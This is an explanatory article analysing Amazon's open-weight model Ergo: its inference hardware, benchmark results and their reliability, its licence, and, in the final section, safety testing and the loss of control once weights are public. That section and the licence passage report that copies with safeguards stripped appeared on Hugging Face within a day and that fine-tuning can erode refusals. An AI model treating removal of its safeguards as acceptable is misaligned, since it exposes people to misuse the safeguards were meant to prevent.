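Trainium3's other features that help Ergo would also help many other models, because mixtures of experts and 4-bit weights are both common. The chip has hardware support for routing tokens to experts, and it can load 4-bit weights for use in 8-bit arithmetic, which AWS says doubles the effective loading rate. Xie and colleagues also call Ergo's design very conservative, so its speed is less likely to depend on something only Ergo has.

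Amazon plans to run other models on Trainium3SR. The basic division between prefill and decode works for any ordinary language model, and AWS told Gillin that the speed-up of about 5.5 times required no change to Ergo. But that figure compares Ergo's speed on two systems. A model with fewer active parameters could be faster than Ergo but gain less from the new chip, if it already spends a smaller share of its time reading weights. Measuring another model on both systems would show how much of the gain carries over to it.

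### Cerebras and Groq

Other companies used SRAM in this way before Amazon. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which leaves room for much more SRAM than an ordinary chip has. Groq links many ordinary-sized chips. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and announced a chip based on it, the Groq 3, in March 2026.

| Chip | Main memory for weights | Bandwidth | Chips needed to store Ergo's 626 GB |
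|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 144 GB of HBM | 4.9 TB/s | 5 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 288 GB of HBM | 8 TB/s | 3 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | about 1,250 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 15 |

The last column counts only the weights and leaves no room for the KV cache. It shows why SRAM systems, though fast, are expensive for a model of Ergo's size.

Turbo's speed is high but not unprecedented. In May 2025 Artificial Analysis measured Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, at 2,522 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and 549 on Groq's. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model that runs on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens per second. These figures are too old to rank the companies' current services.

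Maverick is also much easier to run quickly because it has only 17 billion active parameters. Multiplying active parameters by tokens per second gives 43 trillion for Maverick on Cerebras and 121 trillion for Ergo in Turbo mode. By that measure, Amazon's system does nearly three times as much work per second for one user, but speculative decoding and different number formats make the comparison rough.

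In March 2026 Amazon and Cerebras announced a service for Bedrock in which Trainium handles prefill and Cerebras's processor handles decode, the same division of work as in Trainium3SR.

### How much faster a whole task would be

A faster model does not shorten the time an agent spends waiting for tests, compilers and other tools. Amazon reports that the programming tasks in its internal test set took Ergo an average of 14.3 minutes and Kimi K3.1 Pro 21.7. If Ergo ran at the standard speed and spent half its time writing, Turbo would cut its average to about 8.5 minutes, or to about 5 minutes if writing took 80 per cent of the time.

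## Benchmark results from Amazon and from independent testers

Ergo is the best American open-weight model on 11 of the 12 benchmarks in Amazon's announcement. Among the eight open-weight models Amazon compared, it comes first on four tests, second on seven and sixth on one. The newest closed models solve far more of the longest tasks, but Ergo almost matches them on some other tests. Amazon itself ran ten of the 12 tests on Ergo. The few independent results mostly agree with Amazon's, although Ergo scores a modest 38 out of 100 on the general index from Artificial Analysis.

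### What the tests ask a model to do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. Most of the 12 run the model as an agent with files and tools, and score what it has produced by the end. The most common score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves at the first attempt. Testers often run each task several times and average the results to reduce the effect of chance. Each run still counts as a first attempt, so a task solved in two runs out of three counts as two-thirds.

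Amazon drew the tasks in FMR-Bench, its internal test set, from businesses as different as retail and chip design. AI SWE, the part Amazon features most, consists of software engineering tasks. Ultra Long Horizon has much longer ones. Code Quality scores the model's code against a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. A rubric can penalise code that passes every test but is repetitive or hard for colleagues to change.

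Four of the public tests are about programming. In DeepSWE, the agent makes substantial changes to existing open-source projects, and the test checks how the changed program behaves. FrontierSWE v2 has larger projects that can take an agent hours. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks, which according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* include software, security, hardware and media work. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Amazon reports how many programs a model "almost resolved", meaning its version passes at least 95 per cent of the tests.

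Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 consists of 70 research tasks that specialists wrote and reviewed, in fields from biology to engineering. FrontierML covers machine-learning work.

The other three tests are about office work. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on 657 private tasks from a test by the software company Zapier. The agent works in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other business programs. Each task has objectives and conditions, called guardrails, that the agent must not break. The score is the percentage of objectives achieved, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Suppose a task is to update four customer records without emailing anyone. An agent that updates three records scores 75, while one that updates all four but sends an email scores 0. Software checks the final state of the programs, so the score does not depend on a judge's opinion.

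Briefcase-AA, which Artificial Analysis itself calls AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects that each last several weeks. The agent searches through emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and other files, and produces documents such as memos and presentations. Other AI models then check the work against a rubric and compare it with rival submissions. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of *D* points should win this share of its comparisons:

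expected wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, a rating of 1000.

GDPval-AA uses tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations in nine industries. Amazon reports a "weighted score" on version 1.0. The current version, 2.1, produces an Elo rating, so results from the two versions can't be compared.

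### Ergo's scores

| Test | Ergo | Rank among eight open-weight models | Best closed model | Who tested Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (FMR-Bench) | 65.4 | 1 | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) | Amazon |
| Ultra Long Horizon (FMR-Bench) | 20.5 | 1 | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) | Amazon |
| Code Quality (FMR-Bench) | 32.1 | 1 | 51.6 (Fable 5.2) | Amazon |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 2 | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) | Amazon |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 1 | 69.9 (Fable 5.2) | Amazon |
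| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 2 | 65.2 (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | Amazon |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 2 | 68.8 (Opus 5.5) | Amazon |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 2 | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) | Amazon |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 2 | 57.5 (Opus 5.5) | Amazon |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 2 | 76.4 (Fable 5.2) | Independent |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 6 | 90.8 (Opus 5.5) | Amazon |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (Elo) | 1615 | 2 | 1797 (Opus 5.5) | Independent |

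Amazon compared Ergo with five closed models: Anthropic's Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and older Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and older GPT-5.5. It included no Google models, although Artificial Analysis wrote in September that Gemini 4 Argon had put Google back among the top three laboratories. The best closed score on some tests may therefore be higher than the table shows. Amazon also compared Ergo with open-weight models, but none from DeepSeek.

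Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and runs its loop, and on how much reasoning the tester allows. GPT-5.5 has a Briefcase rating of 1135 in Amazon's table, 135 points above the rating that Artificial Analysis fixed for the same model at medium effort. The higher rating probably comes from a higher effort setting. Differences this large make it risky to compare results from different testers. Amazon does this in several rows, because it took some of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards.

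Small tests leave room for luck as well. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Ergo scored 46.2 per cent on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a standard error of about 6 points. It could easily score anywhere from 34 to 58 per cent on a different set of 66 similar tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all the models face the same tasks.

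### The claim to be first among American models

Amazon says that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports. Three of these are the parts of FMR-Bench, and the other four are public. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, is the closest American model on all seven. Ergo leads it by 5.6 points on FrontierSWE v2, 6.9 on DeepSWE, 11.3 on ProgramBench and 33.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Ergo is also the best American open-weight model on the two science and machine-learning tests, AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA.

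GDPval-AA is the exception. Five open-weight models score higher than Ergo there, and two of them are American:

| Model | Country | GDPval-AA 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 89.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 88.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 87.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 86.7 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | United States | 86.3 |
| Ergo | United States | 86.2 |

Ergo is third among American models on GDPval-AA 1.0, though its gap to Muse Spark Open is only 0.1 points. This is weak evidence against Ergo, because the test hardly separates good models from bad ones. All 13 models in Amazon's table score between 78.7 and 90.8. Fable 5.2, the best model on half of the 12 tests, scores lower than Ergo, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra gets 78.7 despite scoring below 5 on every coding test. Artificial Analysis now lists GDPval-AA among its legacy tests.

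Amazon's very low coding scores for Nemotron are believable, at least for long tasks with tools. Nemotron's independent score on AutomationBench-AA is also low, at 3.0 compared with Ergo's 70.0, and its Briefcase rating is 879. Without these results, readers might suspect that Amazon ran Nemotron badly, because in May Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) called it the most intelligent American open-weight model.

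In its announcement, Amazon also makes the stronger claim that Ergo ranks first among all open-weight models on FrontierSWE v2. Ergo scored 31.5 in Amazon's own run, and GLM-5.3 scored 30.2 on an independent leaderboard. A 1.3-point gap between scores from different testers is effectively a tie.

### How close Ergo is to the newest closed models

Peter DeSantis said in his keynote that Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models" but that "it's close", Millward reports. This is a fair description of its results on four of the 12 tests. Ergo is one point behind Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE and ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench-AA it is 6.4 points behind Fable 5.2 and slightly ahead of the other two. Going by its Briefcase rating, it would win about 56 per cent of comparisons with GPT-6 Astra but only 26 per cent with Opus 5.5. On GDPval-AA, nearly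 every model is close.

The gaps on Amazon's own tests are much larger. On AI SWE, Ergo solves 65.4 per cent of the tasks and Opus 5.5 solves 85.3 per cent, so Ergo fails more than twice as often. On Ultra Long Horizon, Ergo solves 20.5 per cent and Fable 5.2 solves 72.6 per cent, three and a half times as many. Ergo also scores less than half as high as the best closed model on FrontierSWE v2, ProgramBench, Terminal-Bench Science and FrontierML.

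The gaps are so large partly because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps of equal difficulty, and the model must get every step right. A model that completes 20.5 per cent of such tasks gets each step right about 85 per cent of the time, because 0.85^10 is about 0.2. A model that completes 72.6 per cent gets each step right about 97 per cent of the time. A difference of 12 percentage points on each step thus becomes a difference of 52 points over ten steps, so two models can look similar on short tasks and very different on long ones. The calculation is only an illustration, because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes.

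Long projects are hard even for leading models. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine of them on 69 chains of five to 15 engineering tasks. Each task starts from the code the agent has already written, so a poor early design causes trouble later. The best model solved 18.5 per cent of the chains, and 38 chains were not solved by any model. The test did not include Ergo, which came out a month later. The results suggest that Fable 5.2's score of 72.6 per cent on Ultra Long Horizon does not guarantee that closed models can handle long projects in general, though the two tests may differ in difficulty as well as in the models they cover.

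DeSantis also said that Ergo was "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago". The previous-generation models in Amazon's table are GPT-5.5, which Ergo beats on all 12 tests, and Opus 4.8, which it beats on 11, although its lead on FrontierSWE v2 is just 0.3 points. However, these were not the newest closed models a few months before Ergo's release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available by 17 August, when the programmer Simon Willison mentioned a version of it on his blog. Artificial Analysis uses another version of GPT-5.6 as a judge for AA-Briefcase, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Amazon's table includes neither GPT-5.6 nor Opus 5, so it doesn't show whether Ergo is ahead of them.

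### A private test written by the model's maker

Amazon calls FMR-Bench the most objective measure of how well Ergo will do on customers' problems, because the company kept the data for the benchmark's tasks out of training. The argument for private tests is that a public benchmark loses its value once its tasks or solutions get into training data. A model can then reproduce a solution it has seen instead of working one out. Training on very similar tasks can also inflate its score.

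Amazon held this view before it had Ergo's results to promote. Rohit Prasad, then its head of AI, said "None of these benchmarks are real" in a newsletter interview a year before the release (Sources, *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*, 2025). He wanted all developers to use the same training data, and he wanted the test tasks to be completely held out. FMR-Bench meets only the second condition.

Ergo could have an advantage over its rivals even if the test tasks were kept out of its training. Amazon's code has its own conventions, tools and habits, which Ergo could have learned from other Amazon code. It is unknown whether Ergo was trained on such code. Amazon also chose the tasks, the graders and which results to publish, and outsiders can't rerun the test because they don't have access to it.

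A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on it, by trying many versions and releasing the one that scores best. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on a test of 200 tasks, and each version has a 60 per cent chance of solving any given task. If the results were all independent, the best-scoring version would typically score about 66 per cent, despite being no better than the others. It is not known whether Amazon used FMR-Bench to choose between versions of Ergo.

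Ergo ranks first among open-weight models on all three private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. This could be because Amazon's testing favoured its own model or because some rivals had prepared more specifically for the public tests.

Ergo looks worse against the closed models on the private test. It leads Opus 5.5 by 2.9 points on DeepSWE but trails it by 19.9 on AI SWE. A test designed to favor Ergo probably wouldn't have produced that result. Amazon had no reason to exaggerate Ergo's distance from the best closed models, so FMR-Bench is more convincing evidence of that gap than of Ergo's lead over other open-weight models.

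Outside testers can keep tasks private and have no model of their own to promote. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the best result in September, at 38.8 per cent. But the test has only ten tasks, so a single task can change a score by up to ten points. AutomationBench-AA is also independent and keeps its tasks private, and it has many more of them. Ergo's score of 70.0 there, the second highest among the open-weight models, is therefore one of the most trustworthy results in Amazon's table, though the benchmark measures office work, not programming.

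### Time and cost per task

Amazon describes Ergo as 50 per cent faster than Kimi K3.1 Pro on AI SWE, at 10 per cent lower cost. The speed claim is correct, because Ergo gets through about 4.2 tasks an hour and Kimi K3.1 Pro 2.8. Ergo takes 34 per cent less time per task and costs 11 per cent less.

Amazon's averages for time and cost leave out how often each model succeeds. Dividing them by the success rates gives the time and cost for each task actually solved:

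| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 14.3 min | 21.7 min | 34% less |
| Cost per task | $1.41 | $1.58 | 11% less |
| Share solved | 65.4% | 58.6% | 6.8 points more |
| Time per solved task | 21.9 min | 37.0 min | 41% less |
| Cost per solved task | $2.16 | $2.70 | 20% less |

By this measure, Ergo's cost advantage is larger than Amazon claims. It is also less certain, because the success rates come from the test on which Ergo is most likely to have an advantage. If both models had solved the same share of tasks, the cost advantage would be only 11 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the time a developer spends discovering that an attempt has failed, which can easily cost more than using the model.

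Time per task depends on the host as well as the model, so Ergo would take longer on a slower server and Kimi K3.1 Pro might take less time on a faster one. Amazon's chart of time and cost includes no other models, so it doesn't show whether a closed model with a higher price per token would cost more per solved task.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Cornelißen reports that Ergo scores 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. The current version of the index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories that count equally: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

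Amazon's table includes four of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index, so it can be used to estimate where Ergo's 38 points come from. To fit the Briefcase rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Ergo's 1615 becomes 55.8 per cent. The two Terminal-Bench scores are from Amazon's runs, and Artificial Analysis may have measured slightly different scores.

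| Test | Weight in the index | Ergo's score | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 55.8 | 8.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 46.2 | 4.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 70.0 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 15% | 21.3 | 3.2 |
| The other five tests together | 55% | about 33 (implied) | 18.3 |
| Total | 100% | | 38 |

The five tests that Amazon does not report cover quite different abilities:

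- FrontierCode 2.0 (15 per cent of the index) asks for changes to open-source projects and grades whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Failing any essential check gives a score of zero.
- AA-Omniscience (15 per cent) has 3,000 factual questions. It rewards correct answers and penalises a model for making up an answer when it doesn't know one.
- HLE-Diamond (10 per cent) consists of 1,000 very difficult academic questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.
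- CritPt v2 (10 per cent) sets research problems in physics, and the index uses the 40 hardest.
- GDP.pdf (5 per cent) tests whether a model can answer questions about long professional documents.

Ergo averages about 44 on the four tests in Amazon's table and about 33 on the other five. Those five are probably just harder, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's average drops slightly more, from about 54 to about 42. Ergo's lower average on them is therefore little reason to think that Amazon left out the tests on which Ergo does badly.

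Coding accounts for only a quarter of this index, so a model can do very well on coding tests and less well on the index. A model trained mainly on code may also have learned fewer facts about medicine or history. This matters less for a programming agent, which can look up most of what it needs, but it lowers the score on a test of recall. Ergo also can't process images, and 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include one. Getting all of these wrong would lower its index score by at most 2.7 points.

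Ergo's score on the index also depends on which coding tests are included. The index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Ergo is well behind the best open-weight model, but not DeepSWE, FrontierSWE v2 or ProgramBench, on which it is close or slightly ahead. Ergo can also rank high on a test and still fail most of the tasks, as it does on Terminal-Bench Science, where it is second among eight models.

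Ergo's score of 38 is not comparable with scores from older versions of the index, which used different tests. On older versions, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 48 in May, and Willison reported in August a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with a small fraction of Ergo's parameters. On the four current tests in Amazon's table, weighted as in the index, Nemotron averages about 7 and Ergo 44.

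### Results from early users

The Agent Arena Index combines users' experience with data on task completion from millions of sessions, rather than using a fixed set of questions. Ergo scored 1,108, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). That made it fourth among open-weight models and the highest-ranked American one, four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small. Inkling does better in general chat and uses 17 billion parameters per token, compared with Ergo's 55 billion. Ergo had been available for just three days, so its four-point lead may not last.

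Ergo ranked 32nd among all the models in the index, behind 28 closed models and three open-weight ones. Some of the 28 may be variants of the same model, but the ranking is still hard to reconcile with DeSantis's use of the word "close".

The index also gives a median cost of $0.28 per task for Ergo, about 40 per cent less than the $0.47 for MiniMax-M4, previously the cheapest open-weight model by this measure. Amazon's average of $1.41 on AI SWE is five times Ergo's median in the index, but the two figures don't conflict, because the tasks are different and a few very expensive tasks raise an average much more than a median.

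An early test in Japanese found a weakness that Amazon's benchmarks would miss. A few hours after the release, a Japanese engineer who writes under a pen name compared eight open-weight models on Bedrock, using 40 questions of his own and asking each one twice. The questions covered facts, arithmetic, following instructions, code and things that do not exist. *【速報】AWSが1.1兆パラメータの怪物「Amazon Ergo」を投下！* (はしもと, 2026) reports that Ergo got 78 of 80 answers right and tied for third place. Kimi K3.1 got all 80 right, but the difference was not statistically significant. The questions were too easy to rank the best models, since their scores were so close to the maximum.

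The test was more informative about speed and cost. Ergo generated about 290 tokens per second, including its reasoning, compared with Amazon's figure of 400 or more. For long answers, about 12 seconds passed before any text appeared, because Bedrock sent nothing while the model was reasoning. The reasoning also adds to the cost. Requests to Ergo cost about 6.6 times as much as the same requests to DeepSeek V3.2, an older model.

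Kimi K3.1 generated text about as fast as Ergo. If the same is true of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the system Amazon used, Ergo's shorter times on AI SWE come mainly from generating less text or using its tools more efficiently.

Ergo's weakness was that it sometimes used the wrong language. It answered one Japanese question entirely in Chinese and mixed Korean words into another answer. Reinforcement learning can cause a model to mix languages when nothing in the training penalises it, so these errors don't show that Amazon trained Ergo on text from a Chinese model. Amazon labels Ergo a model for English, so companies that need answers in another language should test for this fault before using it.

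## What the licence allows and forbids

Most companies can use Ergo free of charge, including in products they sell. The main exception is companies that sell access to the model itself, which need a separate agreement with Amazon once their group's total revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Amazon publishes the terms, the Amazon Ergo Open-Weights License, alongside the weights on Hugging Face.

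According to Cornelißen, anyone may run Ergo, fine-tune it, modify it, and give away or sell copies. Every copy must include the licence, but nobody has to credit Amazon. An acceptable-use policy in the same document applies to every use, including research and internal work.

Passing on the licence may matter for enforcement. A licence can rest on copyright or contract, but it is unclear whether copyright protects trained weights. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) lists this uncertainty among the reasons for writing a new licence for AI models. If copyright doesn't protect Ergo's weights, Amazon would have to rely more on contract, and it could hardly enforce a contract against someone who never received the terms.

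### The hosting rule

The licence sets a condition for what it calls a "Model as a Service business". AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) describes this as a business that lets other people run or fine-tune models, control the inputs and receive the outputs. If the business's group has gross revenue above $20 million in any 12-month period, the business "must enter into a separate written agreement with Amazon" before it offers Ergo or a customised version of it.

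Revenue here includes everything the company and its affiliates earn, not only what they earn from Ergo. Licences usually define affiliates by control. NVIDIA (2026), for example, counts owning half of a company's shares as control in its open model agreement.

The licence exempts companies that use Ergo "as a component to power features of the Licensee's own product or service". For example, a software company with $500 million in revenue could build a customer support chat on Ergo without an agreement, because the chat is a feature of its own product. This holds however much the company earns. It would need an agreement if it also sold hosted access, such as a key that let customers send Ergo any prompt from their own programs.

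A start-up that sells access to Ergo by the token can't use this exemption, but if it earns $6 million a year, it is below the threshold and can host Ergo at any price. The limit applies to any 12 months, so the start-up has to track a running total. One that earned $1 million in its first month and grew by 10 per cent a month would have earned $18.5 million after 11 months and $21.4 million after 12. A start-up could also cross the threshold immediately if a larger company bought it, because the buyer's revenue would then count.

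The rule is hardest on large groups with a minor hosting business. A telecoms group with $3 billion in revenue might earn only $200,000 from a service that gives other businesses access to language models. It would still need an agreement before adding Ergo to that service, because its total revenue is 150 times the limit. It could use Ergo throughout its own offices without asking Amazon.

Some products are harder to classify, such as a simple programming assistant whose customers might write any prompt and get back the code Ergo writes almost unchanged. The more features the company adds, such as project search or automatic testing, the more clearly Ergo is only a component. A cloud company that only rents out GPUs appears to fall outside the rule even if a customer installs Ergo on them, because it isn't providing the model. European companies that want to run Ergo on rented servers in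 the EU would depend on this reading.

For a hosting business, $20 million is a low limit. At $5 per GPU-hour, a host that spent all $20 million of its revenue on hardware could rent about 57 eight-GPU servers for a year. Most of the six outside companies that already offer Ergo are smaller hosts, according to AI Founders. It is not public whether any larger inference company has signed an agreement with Amazon.

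### The acceptable-use policy

The policy forbids the usual misuses, including fraud and attacks on other people's computer systems. Amazon also says that Ergo is not meant for people under 18.

Amazon requires anyone who uses Ergo for decisions with serious consequences in credit, medicine, employment or law to provide human oversight, test the system and inform the end users. An American bank could therefore use Ergo to help decide on loans, but could not leave the decisions to the model alone.

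Amazon goes further for some uses in the European Union. Article 6 of the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in products such as medical devices and machinery, or if they serve listed purposes such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A system for a listed purpose can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

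According to Cornelißen, Amazon states that it did not intend, design or test Ergo for high-risk uses, and anyone who builds a high-risk system with it bears the risk alone. As he describes it, this is closer to a disclaimer than a ban. A European bank that used Ergo to assess borrowers would have to meet the same conditions as the American one, and also satisfy the Act's rules for high-risk systems with a model Amazon had not tested for that purpose.

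Amazon may have a legal reason for the statement. Under Article 25 of the Act, if one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help that company by providing information and technical access. That duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system in this way.

The licence also forbids using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, and researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages of it word for word. The ban helps protect any private information in the data. But Amazon has not said what text it used, and extracting that text is one of the few ways outsiders could find out. A programmer who suspects that Amazon trained Ergo on their code would risk breaking the licence by trying to extract it.

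The licence also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Copies with the safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face, and using one breaks the licence. So does training Ergo specifically to stop refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which the licence permits, can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests by accident. A company that gets this side effect from fine-tuning Ergo on its own code does not appear to have broken the rule, because it did not bypass the safeguards deliberately.

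### What the licence leaves out

The licence has no rule on using Ergo's outputs to train other models, as in distillation. By contrast, Meta's original Llama 2 licence banned using outputs to improve any other AI model, and Meta later narrowed the ban, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Tencent's current licence for its Hunyuan models has a similar restriction.

Without a ban, training on Ergo's outputs is probably allowed. The remaining risk is that Amazon might treat a model trained this way as a customised version of Ergo and apply the hosting rule to it. People who use Ergo through Bedrock should also check AWS's service terms, which may differ from the licence for the downloaded weights.

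The licence also does not specify which country's law governs it or which courts would hear a dispute. Licensees in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract with Amazon Media EU S.à r.l. in Luxembourg. When a contract names no governing law, EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the party providing the main service is based, so a court in the EU would probably apply Luxembourg law.

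### Why Ergo is not open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, maintains the most widely used definition of open source software. The definition forbids restrictions on any field of use, so the hosting rule and the acceptable-use policy each disqualify Ergo. Even a ban on fraud would disqualify it, because open source licences leave crime to the criminal law. The definition also requires that everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without agreeing to an additional licence, but large hosts of Ergo have to sign one.

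In 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI. Under it, people must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must release the parameters, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Amazon has published Ergo's parameters but not that information about its training data.

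A more permissive licence alone would therefore not make Ergo open source AI. Amazon's description of the model as "fully open-weights" is accurate, since that label does not imply any particular terms of use.

### How the terms compare with those of other models

Kimi, GLM and Nemotron are the most useful comparisons because a company choosing an open-weight model might well consider them instead of Ergo. Liquid AI, an American maker of small models, has a stricter revenue rule.

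| Model | Who faces an extra condition | The condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Companies that sell access to models, with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months | A separate agreement with Amazon |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts with revenue above $10 billion | Extra terms for hosting |
| Kimi K2 | Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Displaying the name "Kimi K2" |
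| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nobody | None based on revenue |
| Liquid AI's models | Companies with revenue above $10 million | A separate licence for any commercial use |

The threshold for GLM-5.3, which AI Founders takes from a comparison in the online publication Towards AI, is 500 times Ergo's. Kimi K2's limit is also $20 million, but per month, and above it the product's owner only has to display the model's name. The Kimi K2 licence dates from 2025, and it is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same terms.

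Nemotron 3 Ultra has the most permissive terms of these models. NVIDIA released it under version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a standard licence for AI models. Version 1.0, reproduced in AboutCode's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" if they keep the legal notices when they pass on copies. It also places no obligations on the model's outputs, so people may use them to train other models, which Ergo's licence neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids.

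In 2025, Amazon, along with Meta, IBM and Microsoft, helped the Linux Foundation write OpenMDW, a permissive licence designed for models like Ergo. Amazon chose to write a more restrictive licence for Ergo.

Liquid AI's terms are stricter for ordinary businesses than Amazon's. Under Liquid AI's *LFM License*, a company that passes $10 million in revenue must request a commercial licence to keep using the models commercially. The software company with the support chat would need one, although it can use Ergo freely. Liquid AI exempts qualified non-profits for research and other non-commercial uses.

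### The arguments for and against limiting hosts

The main argument for the hosting rule is that the developer pays for training and a rival host does not. Suppose it costs any host 80 cents to process a million tokens with Ergo. A rival cloud could charge 85 cents and make a profit, while Amazon would also have to recover what it spent building the model. If rivals can always undercut the developer, companies have less reason to publish strong models. A hosting rule lets the developer refuse rival hosts or charge them a fee, without restricting most other users.

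Software companies have used the same argument against Amazon. In 2021 Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, dropped its open source licence because AWS was selling the software as a service. Amazon objected that Elasticsearch would no longer be open source, and continued to develop the last open source version under the name OpenSearch.

Amazon also benefited from a permissive licence in 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models under Apache 2.0. Microsoft had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's API on its Azure cloud, according to the technology news site GeekWire. But the licence allowed any cloud provider, including Amazon, to host the new models.

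Critics object that Amazon now decides which large companies may compete with it. Customers of an open-weight model normally benefit when hosts compete on price and location. InferenceNet already charges 10 per cent less than Bedrock for Ergo, so small hosts can still put some pressure on Amazon's price. But a host that attracts enough customers will reach the $20 million limit and need Amazon's permission to continue. A large European cloud provider would need the same permission to offer Ergo with processing within the EU, which Bedrock does not.

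Most users can do nearly anything lawful with Ergo, so Thomas Claburn of The Register, whom AI Founders quotes, overstates their restrictions when he writes that the weights may be open but what people can do with them is not. Julien Simon, who writes the newsletter The AI Realist, calls the rule for large hosts "a revenue gate, not a ban". It could still work as a ban if Amazon refused to sign an agreement with them or asked too high a price. Amazon does not appear to have published the terms it offers these hosts.

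A higher limit would still keep the biggest rival clouds from reselling Ergo. Microsoft and Google each earn far more than $10 billion a year, so a threshold like GLM-5.3's would cover them. It would also leave specialised inference companies with, say, $100 million in revenue free to host Ergo. These companies don't pay for its training either, so the argument about costs applies to them too, but they are among the hosts most likely to bring prices down.

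## Safety testing, and control once the weights are public

Amazon does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of Ergo. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, the company commits to testing every frontier model before release and publishing information about the tests at launch. A missing evaluation matters more for Ergo than for a closed model, because Amazon can't recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

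### What Amazon gives up by publishing the weights

The maker of a closed model can switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down some of its models worldwide after national security orders from the US government. The government feared that people could get around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5, and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who had raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with the administration. Amazon released Ergo less than six months later. Nobody can shut Ergo down in the same way, because the copies people have already downloaded will keep working even if Amazon takes it off Bedrock and Hugging Face deletes the files.

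Amazon also can't see what people do with those copies. A company that hosts a model can close a customer's account if it notices them trying to break into other companies' networks, but someone who runs Ergo on a rented server has no account with Amazon. Renting the hardware is only a modest obstacle, since eight B200s at $5 an hour each cost $40 an hour.

Downloaded copies also have weaker safeguards. Much of the protection around a closed model comes from filters, separate programs on the maker's servers that check requests and answers. A downloaded copy comes without these filters and keeps only the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, which anyone who can change the weights can also change. Cornelißen reports that copies of Ergo with the safeguards removed were on Hugging Face by 2 December, the day after the release.

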